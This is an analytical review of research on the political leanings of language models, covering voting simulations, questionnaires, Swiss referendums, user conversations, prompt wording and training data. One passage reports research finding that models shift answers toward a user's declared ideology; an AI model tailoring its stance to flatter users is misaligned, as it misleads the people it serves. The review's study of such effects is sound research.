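Aldahoul and colleagues asked 40 language models to decide 1,749 United States Supreme Court cases and fitted a one-dimensional item response model to their answers and the votes of 16 justices. They set the direction of the axis by placing Antonin Scalia on the conservative side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the liberal side. Every language model they plotted fell to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives. But the axis reflects both judicial ideology and whatever makes language models disagree about court cases. The models outnumber the justices, and on the 305 cases without recorded votes by individual justices, only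 the models' answers affect the fit.

### The two-dimensional map of Congress

Aldahoul and colleagues used 1,221 floor votes cast by 1,327 members of Congress since 2007. They told 42 models to pretend to be members of the House and vote on the same bills, then placed the models and legislators on a two-dimensional map using W-NOMINATE.

The first dimension separates Democrats from Republicans almost completely, and the models are spread across most of the gap between the two parties. The second is usually interpreted as civil rights and social justice. According to the map's caption, the models are moderate on the first and liberal on the second. This seems to support the claim that models are progressive on identity and mainstream elsewhere.

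The paper's description of the second dimension contradicts itself. It describes the positive end as conservative and more Republican, but then places most models both "well above the Republican distribution" and on the liberal side of the typical Democrat, which can't both be true if higher means more conservative. Aldahoul and colleagues evidently mean that the models are liberal on this dimension, since the caption and a later summary both describe them that way. But the scaling method doesn't determine which end of a dimension is liberal, or that the dimension concerns civil rights. To confirm both, a researcher would need to check which bills separate the models from most legislators.

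The moderate result on the first dimension is also doubtful, because a model that votes erratically can look moderate. Aldahoul and colleagues counted a vote as +1 if it matched the usual Republican vote and −1 if it matched the usual Democratic one, then calculated each model's variance. The median was 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for court cases. They describe the models as essentially split 50/50 between the parties. That fits the court cases, where a variance of 0.99 means a split of about 55 to 45. For bills, 0.66 means a split of about 79 to 21, which is lopsided but still far less consistent than most legislators' votes. Their explanation is that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative.

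A model's position on the map can mean little. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, is among the most liberal on the first dimension. But when the researchers changed the order of the options "yay", "nay" and "abstain" on bills from one recent Congress, its votes agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict. A simpler count of agreement with each party in that Congress places Llama 3.2 among the most Republican-leaning models.

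### Votes in three European parliaments

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of interpreting the axes by choosing them beforehand. They asked models to vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed the introductions, which often argue for the motion, and kept only the part that proposes action. Most of the models were small, such as Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and the best known were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

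Political scientists have rated the parties in these countries from left to right on economics and from libertarian to traditional on culture. Chen and colleagues searched for the weighted sums of votes that best reproduce the parties' ratings, then applied the same weights to the models' votes. To check the method, they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes. The predictions accounted for between 81 and 97 percent of the variation in the ratings.

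Chen and colleagues summarise the models as centre-left on economics and liberal-progressive on culture, but the Dutch results don't support the description of culture. On the cultural scale, which runs from 0 to 10, the progressive Dutch parties score about 1 to 2 and the models about 5 to 6, near moderate and mildly traditional parties such as the Christian Democrats. On economics the models score about 4 to 6, the range in which Chen and colleagues place the centre-left parties. If anything, these models are closer to the progressive parties on economics than on culture.

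In a direct comparison of votes, however, the models agreed most often with left-wing and progressive Dutch parties, and least with the far-right PVV and FvD. A small model's central place on the cultural scale may reflect inconsistent votes rather than moderate views. The formula adds up weighted votes, so a model that voted with the progressives on half the motions and at random on the rest would score about halfway between the progressives' score and the score expected from random voting.

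On the map for Spain, the models form a nearly straight diagonal from left and libertarian towards right and traditional. A model's place on one axis almost determines its place on the other, so a single number would describe well how these models differ. But the method could also produce this pattern. If Spanish parties that are further right on economics are also more traditional on culture, the formulas for the two scales will use similar weights, and almost any set of votes will land near a diagonal.

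Chen and colleagues also tested the same motions with each party named in turn as the proposer. Most models were less likely to support a motion attributed to a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini showed this pattern in all three countries. Naming a party can therefore shift answers on unrelated subjects in the same direction, so answers to questions that mention parties may look more one-dimensional than answers to questions about the policies alone.

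### Comparing three questionnaires

If two questionnaires have an axis with the same name, models that score high on one should score high on the other. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 26 models the Political Compass and two other online tests, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times each. SapplyValues divides social questions into two axes, authority against liberty and progressive against conservative.

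Across the models' average scores, the Compass social axis correlated at about 0.64 with progressive views on SapplyValues (more libertarian models were more progressive) and at only about 0.05 with authority. A language model's "libertarian" score on the Compass therefore reflects its answers on cultural change more than its answers on the power of the state. This matters for the claim about identity, because one test may classify a model as progressive where another would classify it as anti-authoritarian.

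However, the models hardly differed on authority. They all scored between −0.4 and +2.1, except Grok 4, which was far towards the liberty end at −4.4. With so little variation, a weak correlation was likely whatever the Compass axis measures.

Sakhawat and colleagues give 0.72 as the main correlation for progressive views and say it corresponds to the 0.64 once the scales point in the same direction. But reversing a scale only changes a correlation's sign, so the two figures must come from different data. The published significance values suggest that 0.72 comes from a separate experiment, in which seven models answered under ten wordings.

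The same seems true of their finding that the tests' economic axes correlate strongly (above 0.9). The published averages for all 26 models give correlations of only about 0.71 between the Compass and 8Values, and 0.53 between the Compass and SapplyValues. Even how economically left a model appears therefore depends on the test. GPT-4.1, for example, is further left than most of the models on the Compass but closer to the centre than most on SapplyValues.

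Sakhawat and colleagues also argue that the four axes of 8Values separate groups of models more clearly than the two axes of the Compass. Their measure, the silhouette score, rises towards 1 as models get closer to their own group and further from the nearest other group. With two groups, the score is 0.42 for 8Values and 0.34 for the Compass. With three, the Compass scores higher, at 0.46 against 0.42, so the comparison doesn't show that describing the models requires four dimensions.

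### A cue that moved two axes in opposite directions

A more direct test is to try to move a model along the supposed axis. If one axis explains the answers, any instruction that changes the model's position on that axis should move the economic and social scores together, in proportion to their loadings.

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and had the models take the Political Compass test as each person. They then repeated the test with the label "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" added to each description. The table shows the average shift each label caused. Negative numbers mean a shift to the left on economic questions and toward libertarian views on social questions.

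| Model | Economic shift, left-libertarian label | Social shift, left-libertarian label | Economic shift, right-authoritarian label | Social shift, right-authoritarian label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
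| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The left-libertarian label made Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-7B more libertarian on social questions but moved them to the right on economics. Qwen2.5-7B even moved further right under this label than under the right-authoritarian one. A single axis with fixed loadings cannot produce this pattern. In the three largest models, however, the economic shift was always in the same direction as the social one and about half to four-fifths as large, much as a one-axis model predicts.

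The label may partly explain the result. In American politics "libertarian" usually suggests free markets, and a small model may respond to that word and not to "left". The models may also have rejected more of the statements regardless of content. On the Compass, doing so gives a central economic score but a libertarian social one, so models that start on the economic left would appear to move right. The experiment shows that the two scores can diverge in small models, but not that those models have a coherent second dimension.

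### What one axis does well, and why correlations among models mislead

There is a good case for using a single axis to rank models, because one number can order models that differ mainly in how far they lean in a shared direction. Most models resemble one another, as the similar IssueBench profiles showed. Sakhawat and colleagues tested 26 models, and 25 were in the libertarian left quarter of the Political Compass. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the test to five models in English, Spanish and French. All 15 economic scores were left of centre, and 14 of the 15 social scores were libertarian.

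The average scores published by Sakhawat and colleagues allow a rough check of how many dimensions the answers need. Across the 26 models, the correlation between the economic and social scores on the Compass is 0.65, so a single component would explain about 82 percent of the variation in the two standardised scores. Without Grok 4, the correlation rises to 0.84 and the share to 92 percent.

Grok 4 is also a real example of a large residual. A line fitted to the other 25 models predicts an economic score of about −4.8 from Grok 4's social score of −5.8. Its actual economic score is −0.4, a residual of +4.4, whereas the other models typically fall about 0.7 from the line. One axis therefore summarizes those 25 models well but is a very poor summary of Grok 4, the most unusual model.

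A single model can change the correlation from 0.84 to 0.65, so all such figures call for caution. Even if the 26 models were independent, a correlation of 0.65 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.83. They aren't independent, since eight come from OpenAI and four from Meta, and models from the same company often share training data and methods.

The narrow spread among models causes a further problem, because random variation in the answers then makes up more of the differences between them. If the noise in two scores is unrelated,

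observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. Reliability is the variance of the real differences divided by the total variance, including noise. Suppose the true correlation between positions on healthcare and policing is 0.8, and noise adds a variance of 0.25 to each score. If the real differences among voters have a variance of 4, the reliability is 4 / 4.25, or 0.94, and the observed correlation is about 0.75. If the real differences among models have a variance of only 0.25, the reliability is 0.5 and the observed correlation falls to 0.40. The two issues would seem much less connected among models than among voters, although the true connection is the same.

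Errors can also raise the correlation. If some models tend to agree with any statement and the questionnaire codes agreement as left-wing on both issues, this tendency will make the positions look connected. Neither a weak nor a strong correlation among models therefore proves whether they need one axis or several.

### Predicting the issues left out

A better test is to hide some answers and see whether the axis can predict them. Adding an axis always improves the fit to answers already used in the fitting, and 46 axes would reproduce 46 answers perfectly. It improves predictions of hidden answers only if it captures a pattern that extends to them. Marble and Tyler use this method, called cross-validation, to measure constraint and the number of dimensions separately. The data catalogue entry for their study is titled *American Politics Is One-Dimensional, But Politicians Are More Constrained*,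 which summarises their finding. So one axis can be the right number for voters even though it predicts their answers less well than it predicts politicians' answers.

For language models, a researcher could hide every answer on policing, estimate each model's place from the remaining issues, and predict its position on policing. A useful measure of success is

1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

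The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. If one axis scores 0.8 and adding a second raises this only to 0.81, one is enough. If the score is 0.1 with one axis and 0.6 with two, the second is worth having. If both scores are near 0, positions on policing don't follow from positions on the other issues, and the profile has to report them separately.

The average in the formula should be the models' average, not the voters'. If all the models leaned left on healthcare, any method that predicted "left" would beat a guess based on the voters' average, even if it couldn't tell one model from another. The researcher would also need to leave out whole families of models when estimating the loadings. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 may give such similar answers that predicting one's answers from the other's shows only that the models are related.

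## Whether the issue profile survives a different kind of question

People rarely ask chatbots survey questions, so an issue profile built from a questionnaire is useful only if it also predicts how the model answers other kinds of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested this in Switzerland, where politicians answer a detailed questionnaire before elections and parties issue recommendations before national referendums. It gave language models both tasks. The models' answers were closest to those of left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but closest to the positions of centre parties on the referendums.

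### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 referendums

The questionnaire comes from Smartvote, a website that compares voters' answers with those of candidates. Its 75 questions concern proposals such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the possible answers count as 100 ("yes"), 75 ("rather yes"), 25 ("rather no") and 0 ("no"). Barmettler put them in German to 72 models, 66 of which gave enough usable answers, and left out eight questions about dividing up a budget. The benchmark group was 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, from six parties. He measured a model's agreement with a party as

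agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − party's answer)² / 100²)

A "yes" and a "rather yes" are 25 points apart, so the pair scores 100 × (1 − 0.25²), or about 94. A "yes" and a "no" score 0.

All 66 models were close together, to the left of the parliament's average. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. For 37 models, agreement didn't fall steadily from left to right, most often because they agreed most with the moderate Green Liberals. The models were significantly to the left in nine of 13 policy categories. The exceptions were democracy and media, security, foreign policy, and ethics. None of these is an economic category, so the questionnaire results don't support the idea that models are mainstream on economics. The lack of a significant lean on ethics fits the claim better.

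Barmettler then tested nine leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, on 48 proposals that the Swiss voted on between March 2021 and March 2026. The models received the official summary of each proposal and had to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the time, so the main test covered the other eight models.

| Average of eight models | Questionnaire | Referendums |
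|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a party's place from left to right and the model's agreement with it | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Agreement with the Social Democrats minus agreement with The Centre | +4 points | −22 points |

The correlation is −1 if agreement falls at every step from the leftmost party to the rightmost, and +1 if it rises at every step. Five of the eight models agreed most with The Centre, the fourth of the six parties. A peak there is enough to make the correlation positive, so the +0.34 doesn't mean that the models voted with the right. Claude was an exception and agreed most with the Green Liberals on both tasks.

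The correlation rose in all eight models. If each correlation had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would have been a 2 in 256 chance of all eight moving in the same direction, which is the p-value of 0.008 that Barmettler reports.

He also checked whether the models further left on the questionnaire voted further left on the referendums. They didn't (a correlation of −0.25, p = 0.55). But with only eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.55, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The models' questionnaire results were also so similar that they gave little basis for predicting differences in the votes.

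### What could explain the shift

The change of scale explains part of the fall in agreement. On the questionnaire, a "rather yes" against a "rather no" still scores 75, while opposite votes on a referendum score 0. But the change of scale probably doesn't explain why the favourite party changed. The questionnaire's lenient scoring mostly helps centrist parties, whose members give more moderate answers, so switching to yes-or-no votes should have lowered their scores more than the left's. Barmettler concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in the models' positions.

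A bigger problem is that the two tasks cover different proposals, so a model could look left-wing on one and centrist on the other without changing its stance on anything. Barmettler compared averages over each set, so his result shows that a left-right summary didn't carry over from one task to the other. Testing an issue profile would require putting the same proposal to a model in both forms. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) describes such a design, in which models respond to the same political post through five direct questions and two open-ended tasks, a reply and a comment.

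Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious when they face a real bill with costs. However, the questionnaire also asks about specific proposals, and he supplied arguments for and against each one. The main referendum test included only a short summary, but most models changed few votes when he added the full arguments.

He predicts a similar shift in any country where models face concrete trade-offs. Chen and colleagues' study offers some evidence against this, because models voting on real Dutch parliamentary motions still agreed most often with left-wing and progressive parties. Those models were older and mostly small, though.

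Some models may have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler argues that memorization can't explain the shift to the centre, since a result doesn't determine which party a model's votes match. But if centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that reproduces memorized results will match them most often. For models with known release dates, he found no significant difference in how often they matched the results of votes held before and after release. Cohere's Command A, for example, matched 80 percent of the earlier results and 75 percent of the later ones. That comparison includes only eight later votes, and GPT-5.4 is too recent for the same check.

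Two models rejected almost everything. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals (94 percent) and Mistral on 40 (83 percent). The direction of the proposal made little difference:

| Model | No votes when the change was progressive | No votes when the change was conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 88% |

Barmettler calls this an aversion to change. But a "no" in a Swiss referendum normally keeps the existing law, so these votes can't distinguish a preference for current law from a bias towards the word "no", the same ambiguity as in moral dilemmas. Mistral's share of yes votes also varied with the language of the prompt, from 17 percent in German to 82 percent in Romansh, where it refused to answer many questions. That would be strange if the model reliably favoured current law. The other six models voted yes on 45 to 65 percent of the proposals in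 German, so a general habit of rejection can't explain their results.

A single independent researcher conducted the study, which covers one country. It gives good reason to doubt that a left-wing questionnaire score predicts left-wing votes, but much weaker reason to think models are centrist when they face real decisions.

### American bills and court cases

Aldahoul and colleagues also compared models' survey answers with their votes on American bills and Supreme Court cases. For each set of answers, the table gives the variance and the split it corresponds to. An even split has a variance of 1.

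| Answers | Variance | Approximate split |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the voter survey (mean) | 0.60 | 82 to 18 |
| Models on bills (median) | 0.66 | 79 to 21 |
| Models on court cases (median) | 0.99 | 55 to 45 |
| Members of Congress, with or against their own party (median) | 0.19 | 95 to 5 |
| Justices, with or against their own side (median) | 0.30 | 92 to 8 |

Models were nearly as consistent on bills as on the survey, so only the court cases show a clear difference. A split on bills or cases is meaningful only when the parties disagree, but many bills pass with majorities of both parties, and many court decisions are unanimous or nearly so.

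A model's answers can remain consistent but lean in a different political direction when the kind of question changes. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was among the four most liberal models on the voter survey but among the most conservative on the main dimension of the congressional map. A user who chose it for its survey result could therefore get a very different answer about a bill.

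Votes on bills were also more sensitive than survey answers to the order of the answer options. Aldahoul and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if a model always gives the same answer and 0 if its answers agree no more often than they would by chance. When they shuffled the options, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.95 on the 2022 survey but 0.52 on bills from one recent Congress. DeepSeek 3 scored 0.89 and 0.59. Some of the disagreement between surveys and votes may therefore come from noisier votes rather than a different political position.

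### Questions that users had really asked

Aldahoul and colleagues ran a more natural test using 42,300 conversations that people in the United States had held with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A language model identified about 3.5 percent of them as political. The researchers took the first substantive political question from each political conversation of no more than three turns and put it to five newer models. Three other models, which were not told which model had written each reply, then labeled the replies conservative, neutral or liberal. The table shows the majority labels for 883 conversations, in percent.

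| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original replies) | 6.5 | 80.8 | 12.8 | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4 | 66.2 | 20.4 | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 79.6 | 17.6 | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 76.2 | 20.9 | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0 | 64.4 | 29.6 | +23.5 |

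Every model leaned liberal, as on the survey, but about two-thirds or more of each model's replies were neutral. A survey that accepts only "support" or "oppose" can't record neutral replies.

Grok's net lean is small because its liberal and conservative replies partly offset each other. It leaned liberal on criminal justice and economic systems, and conservative on surveillance and on war and the military. The evidence for the conservative leanings is weak. On war and the military, conservative replies outnumbered liberal ones by 5.7 percentage points, or roughly five replies in about 90 conversations. Another 66 conversations asked for alternate histories involving the Nazis, and the judges labelled 59 percent of Grok's replies to these conservative. The replies given that label make up about a third of all Grok's conservative replies, but such a story needn't express a conservative stance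 on any current issue.

The judges also disagreed often. Their average kappa was only 0.38, and all three gave the same label to 52–64 percent of replies, depending on the model. Totals over 883 conversations can be reliable despite a fair amount of such disagreement, but results for a single topic may not be.

Aldahoul and colleagues describe the match between conversations and the survey as "directional rather than issue-by-issue". For example, Mistral Large was strongly conservative on policing in the survey, but Mistral Large 3 was among the most liberal models on criminal justice in the conversations. Policing is only one part of criminal justice, and the two names may refer to different versions of the model. Even so, the survey result would have poorly predicted what users read.

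### The "spinning arrow" and later tests of wording

Changing the task also changes the wording, and wording alone can alter an answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made this criticism of the Political Compass, already a common test for language models, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had instructed models to pick one of the test's four options. Without that instruction, even the most compliant of ten models failed to give a valid answer about a quarter of the time, and GPT-4 never gave one. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 63 argued both sides and only six refused, so forcing a choice had turned balanced replies into positions.

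Röttger and colleagues next asked the same questions in ten nearly identical ways. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Yet both models' overall scores stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the compass under all ten wordings.

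When Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, the usual response changed on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, always from agreement to disagreement. They report that the open-ended answers were further right on economics and more libertarian on social questions. A greater tendency to disagree could produce both shifts because of how the test words its statements.

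Those models are now obsolete, but the problem remains. According to the literature review in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), larger models are more robust but still react to paraphrases and option order. Debevc and colleagues found that the instructions, option order and answer labels all moved Political Compass scores for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Users can also change the answers by describing themselves. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites research on Brazilian politics in which many models moved towards the user's declared ideology.

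One remedy is to vary the wording deliberately and average the results. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, did this with statements from the World Values Survey and, for comparison, the Political Compass. They wrote each of the 89 statements in three versions, one of them politically reversed, and combined these with ten ways of asking, which makes 30 variants. Eleven models answered each variant three times. The score is

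bias = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

where net agreement is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree. A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so a habit of saying yes doesn't count as a political lean. A model with a net agreement of +0.7 on left-wing statements and −0.3 on right-wing ones scores −0.5, on the left.

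The instruction-tuned models generally stayed on the left whichever way the researchers asked, and leaned about equally far left on economic and cultural questions. GPT-4 was close to the centre. Some base models switched sides when the wording changed. The base version of Llama 2 7B, for example, looked moderately left-wing when asked for its "opinion" and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond".

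The choice of questionnaire still mattered. GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey, although the two tests ranked the models similarly. Their Kendall correlation was 0.60 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones, so they put about 80 and 85 percent of pairs of models in the same order. A model's stance on an issue can also depend on the item. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Compass statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect public support, and also with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. Many people would accept both, but a profile with only one of them would place the model on only one side of the issue.

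To test whether wording affects economic and social scores equally, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, gave four small models ten wordings and varied settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The settings mostly made little difference. Wording had a statistically significant effect on the economic score in all four models, but on the social score only in Gemma. The paper prints identical social results for Falcon and Mistral, so one set may be a copying error. When Kamal and colleagues included versions with extra training, wording affected both scores in every model.

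The economic score may be more sensitive simply because it depends on fewer, more heavily weighted questions, so this result doesn't show that models have less stable stances on economics.

### How much of a profile is stable

Aldahoul and colleagues reply to the criticism about wording with tests on newer models. In the main survey, they had told each model to play a voter. They repeated 92 of the questions with three different verbs in the instructions, without the voter role, and with a request to answer as a language model. For the 33 models that took a position often enough, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 with the new verbs and without the voter role, and over 0.6 when models answered as language models. The measure here is Cohen's kappa:

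kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The researchers conclude that the verb makes essentially no difference to the positions. That is true of a model's overall lean, but less so of single answers. If a model supports half of the proposals and opposes the other half, chance agreement is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.7 means that 85 percent of the answers stay the same and about 14 of the 92 change. Kappa also varies widely between models. With the new verbs, it was 0.96 for GPT-4o but 0.52 for Falcon 3. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 0.80 with the new verbs to 0.57 without the voter role.

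Fourteen changed answers may have little effect on an average of 92 answers, because some move it left and others right. They matter more in an issue profile. The 2022 survey has only four questions on immigration. If each answer has a 15 percent chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the four changes is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48 percent. An issue profile therefore needs many more questions or wordings per issue than a left-right score does. IssueBench, with its 1,000 templates, has enough wordings for writing tasks.

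Instruction-tuned models lean left of centre on opinion questions, and this lean is the most stable feature of the profiles. It persists when the questions are reworded and reappears, more weakly, in real conversations. Several stances on individual issues also hold across formats. Models favour environmental protection in voting-advice questions, writing tasks and conversations. Most oppose the death penalty in essays and lean liberal on it in conversations. All five newer models also leaned liberal in conversations about racial equality and about economic inequality, so the supposed contrast between identity and economics doesn't appear there either.

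A model's rank among other models is much less stable, as GLM 5 Turbo shows, and so is its apparent distance from the centre. Stances on policing and criminal justice vary with the task. No study has yet put the same set of issues to current models as survey questions, essays and votes.

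## Why the lean differs from issue to issue

Most models lean left, but not equally on every issue. Aldahoul and colleagues compared models' survey answers with those of American partisans. On healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of models stood to the left of the average strong Democrat. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. An explanation therefore has to cover why the lean varies by issue as well as why models lean left at all.

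| Candidate cause | What it predicts for separate issues |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | A lean that grows after tuning, most of all on issues the tuning examples cover |
| Training text | A strong stance where the text is one-sided and a weak one where it is divided |
| General aims, such as fairness and accuracy | Progressive stances on discrimination and climate science, but none on tax rates |
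| Developers' rules on contested topics | Balanced answers on the topics the rules cover and the original lean elsewhere |
| Intervention on a single issue | One stance out of line with the rest of the profile |

These causes can work together. General aims, for example, reach a model mainly through instruction tuning.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Aldahoul and colleagues gave their survey questions, one set from 2022 and one from 2024, to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version answered each question five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first. The researchers used each version's most common answer to each question to place it on the left-right axis they had fitted to American voters.

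All three families moved left after tuning. On the 2022 questions, Qwen moved 3.4 points, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. On the 2024 questions, they moved 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, respectively. The tuned versions ended at about −2.75 on the 2022 axis, close to the average strong Democrat at −3.06. Llama moved least on the 2022 questions because its base version already stood at −1.73.

Tuning also made the answers more uniform. The base models mixed liberal and conservative answers at least as much as the median voter does, while the tuned models were about as consistent as strong partisans. Aldahoul and colleagues call this result exploratory. Because the base models' central scores came from mixed answers, tuning may have strengthened a faint lean that was already there.

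Comparing a tuned model with its base model is close to an experiment. The tuned model starts out as the base model, so something in the tuning must have caused the change in its lean. But tuning combines example conversations, human preferences and safety training, and the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

Three model families is also a small sample. If each were equally likely to move left or right, all three would move in the same direction a quarter of the time. A fourth, Mistral Nemo, was excluded because its base version always chose whichever option came first.

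Other studies make chance a less likely explanation. Faulborn and colleagues found that base models scored near zero and most tuned versions scored further left. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) compared three more pairs of base and tuned models, from the Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5 families, by how much more positively they wrote about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump. The base models already favoured Biden by 0.127 on neutral questions, and the tuned ones favoured him by 0.184. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) tested models on writing news articles and found a marked political shift only in the instruction-tuned ones. None of these studies covers the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers don't release the base models.

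The shifts in overall score can't explain why the lean differs from issue to issue. If tuning amplified every stance by the same factor, the relative strength of the stances would stay the same as in the base model. To see which stances tuning is likely to change, researchers have to look at the text developers use for it.

### The politics of training text

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* examines the training data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers used two language models to label samples of the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the large web collections used to train base models, about 5.4 percent of documents took a side, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. Documents that took a side were rarer in the tuning data for OLMo 3, at about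 2.5 percent, but they leaned left more heavily, by 6.3 to one in the example conversations and 4.5 to one in the data on preferences between answers.

Another classifier recorded whether each document supported or opposed eight policies. The score for a policy is

stance in the text = (documents in support − documents against) / (documents in support + documents against)

The table gives scores calculated from the published counts for OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3.

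| Policy | Web text | Example conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | +0.60 | +0.94 |
| Liberal society (minority protections, gender equality) | +0.58 | +0.94 |
| Larger welfare state | +0.53 | +0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | +0.23 | +0.71 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.39 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.67 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.42 |
| Tight limits on public spending | −0.56 | −0.53 |

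On free markets and public spending, the web text is one-sided, and the example conversations are no more one-sided. On minority rights and migration, the conversations are much further left than the web text. The conversations also concentrate on social questions. Liberal society accounts for 58 percent of the stances recorded in them, compared with 28 percent in the web text. A model trained on this material would get much of its economic lean early and more of its social lean during tuning. OpenAI's models changed in roughly that order on the Political Compass.

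Welfare doesn't fit this contrast neatly, because it is an economic issue on which the conversations are also further left. Some counts are also small, with only 73 conversations taking a side on spending limits and 104 on migration. But the pattern also appears in the newer data for OLMo 3, where the conversations were significantly more one-sided than the web text on welfare, foreign policy, the environment, liberal society and migration.

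The study found an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances in a model's training text and the stances in its answers, but the wording of the policies inflates this figure. Support is the left-wing position on four of the eight policies and the right-wing position on the other four. A model that leaned left by exactly the same amount on every policy might score +0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the rest. Those scores would have a correlation of 0.93 with the web text in the table. The actual figure for OLMo 3's base model and its main web collection is 0.92. The correlation therefore shows that the text and the models lean the same way, but not that the text explains why a model's lean differs from issue to issue. A better test would recode every policy so that a positive score means left-wing, and then recalculate the correlation.

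Two findings offer better clues about why the lean is uneven. Law and order has the weakest stance both in the training text and in the models' answers. Right-leaning documents focused more on taxation, markets, gun laws and the legal side of abortion, while left-leaning ones focused more on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing. Taxes and guns are two of the three issues on which Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models fell between the two parties, and taxation was also the exception in the reward model results. A model may lean less on issues where the right has written more of its training text.

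The two studies seem to disagree about where the lean begins. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute it mainly to tuning, but in the study of training text, OLMo 3's base model already leans the same way as the tuned versions, only more weakly. Both results are possible if models pick up a weak lean from web text and tuning strengthens it.

All the evidence on training text is correlational, because the researchers didn't change the text and retrain a model. The results therefore don't show how far a model's stance on welfare would move if a developer tried to correct it by adding right-leaning documents about welfare, or whether its stances on other issues would move too.

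### Fairness, avoiding harm and accuracy

Some progressive stances may have no partisan origin. Developers train models to treat people fairly, avoid harm and state facts accurately. A model that learns to decline racist jokes and report climate science correctly will look progressive on race and climate, even if no training example mentions a party.

One of the most common topics in the politically slanted tuning conversations for OLMo 3 has keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect". A classifier could easily count a reply that declines to stereotype a group as support for minority protections. This may partly explain why 1,466 of the OLMo 2 conversations supported a liberal society and only 43 opposed it, but that is conjecture, since the researchers didn't separate such replies from arguments about policy.

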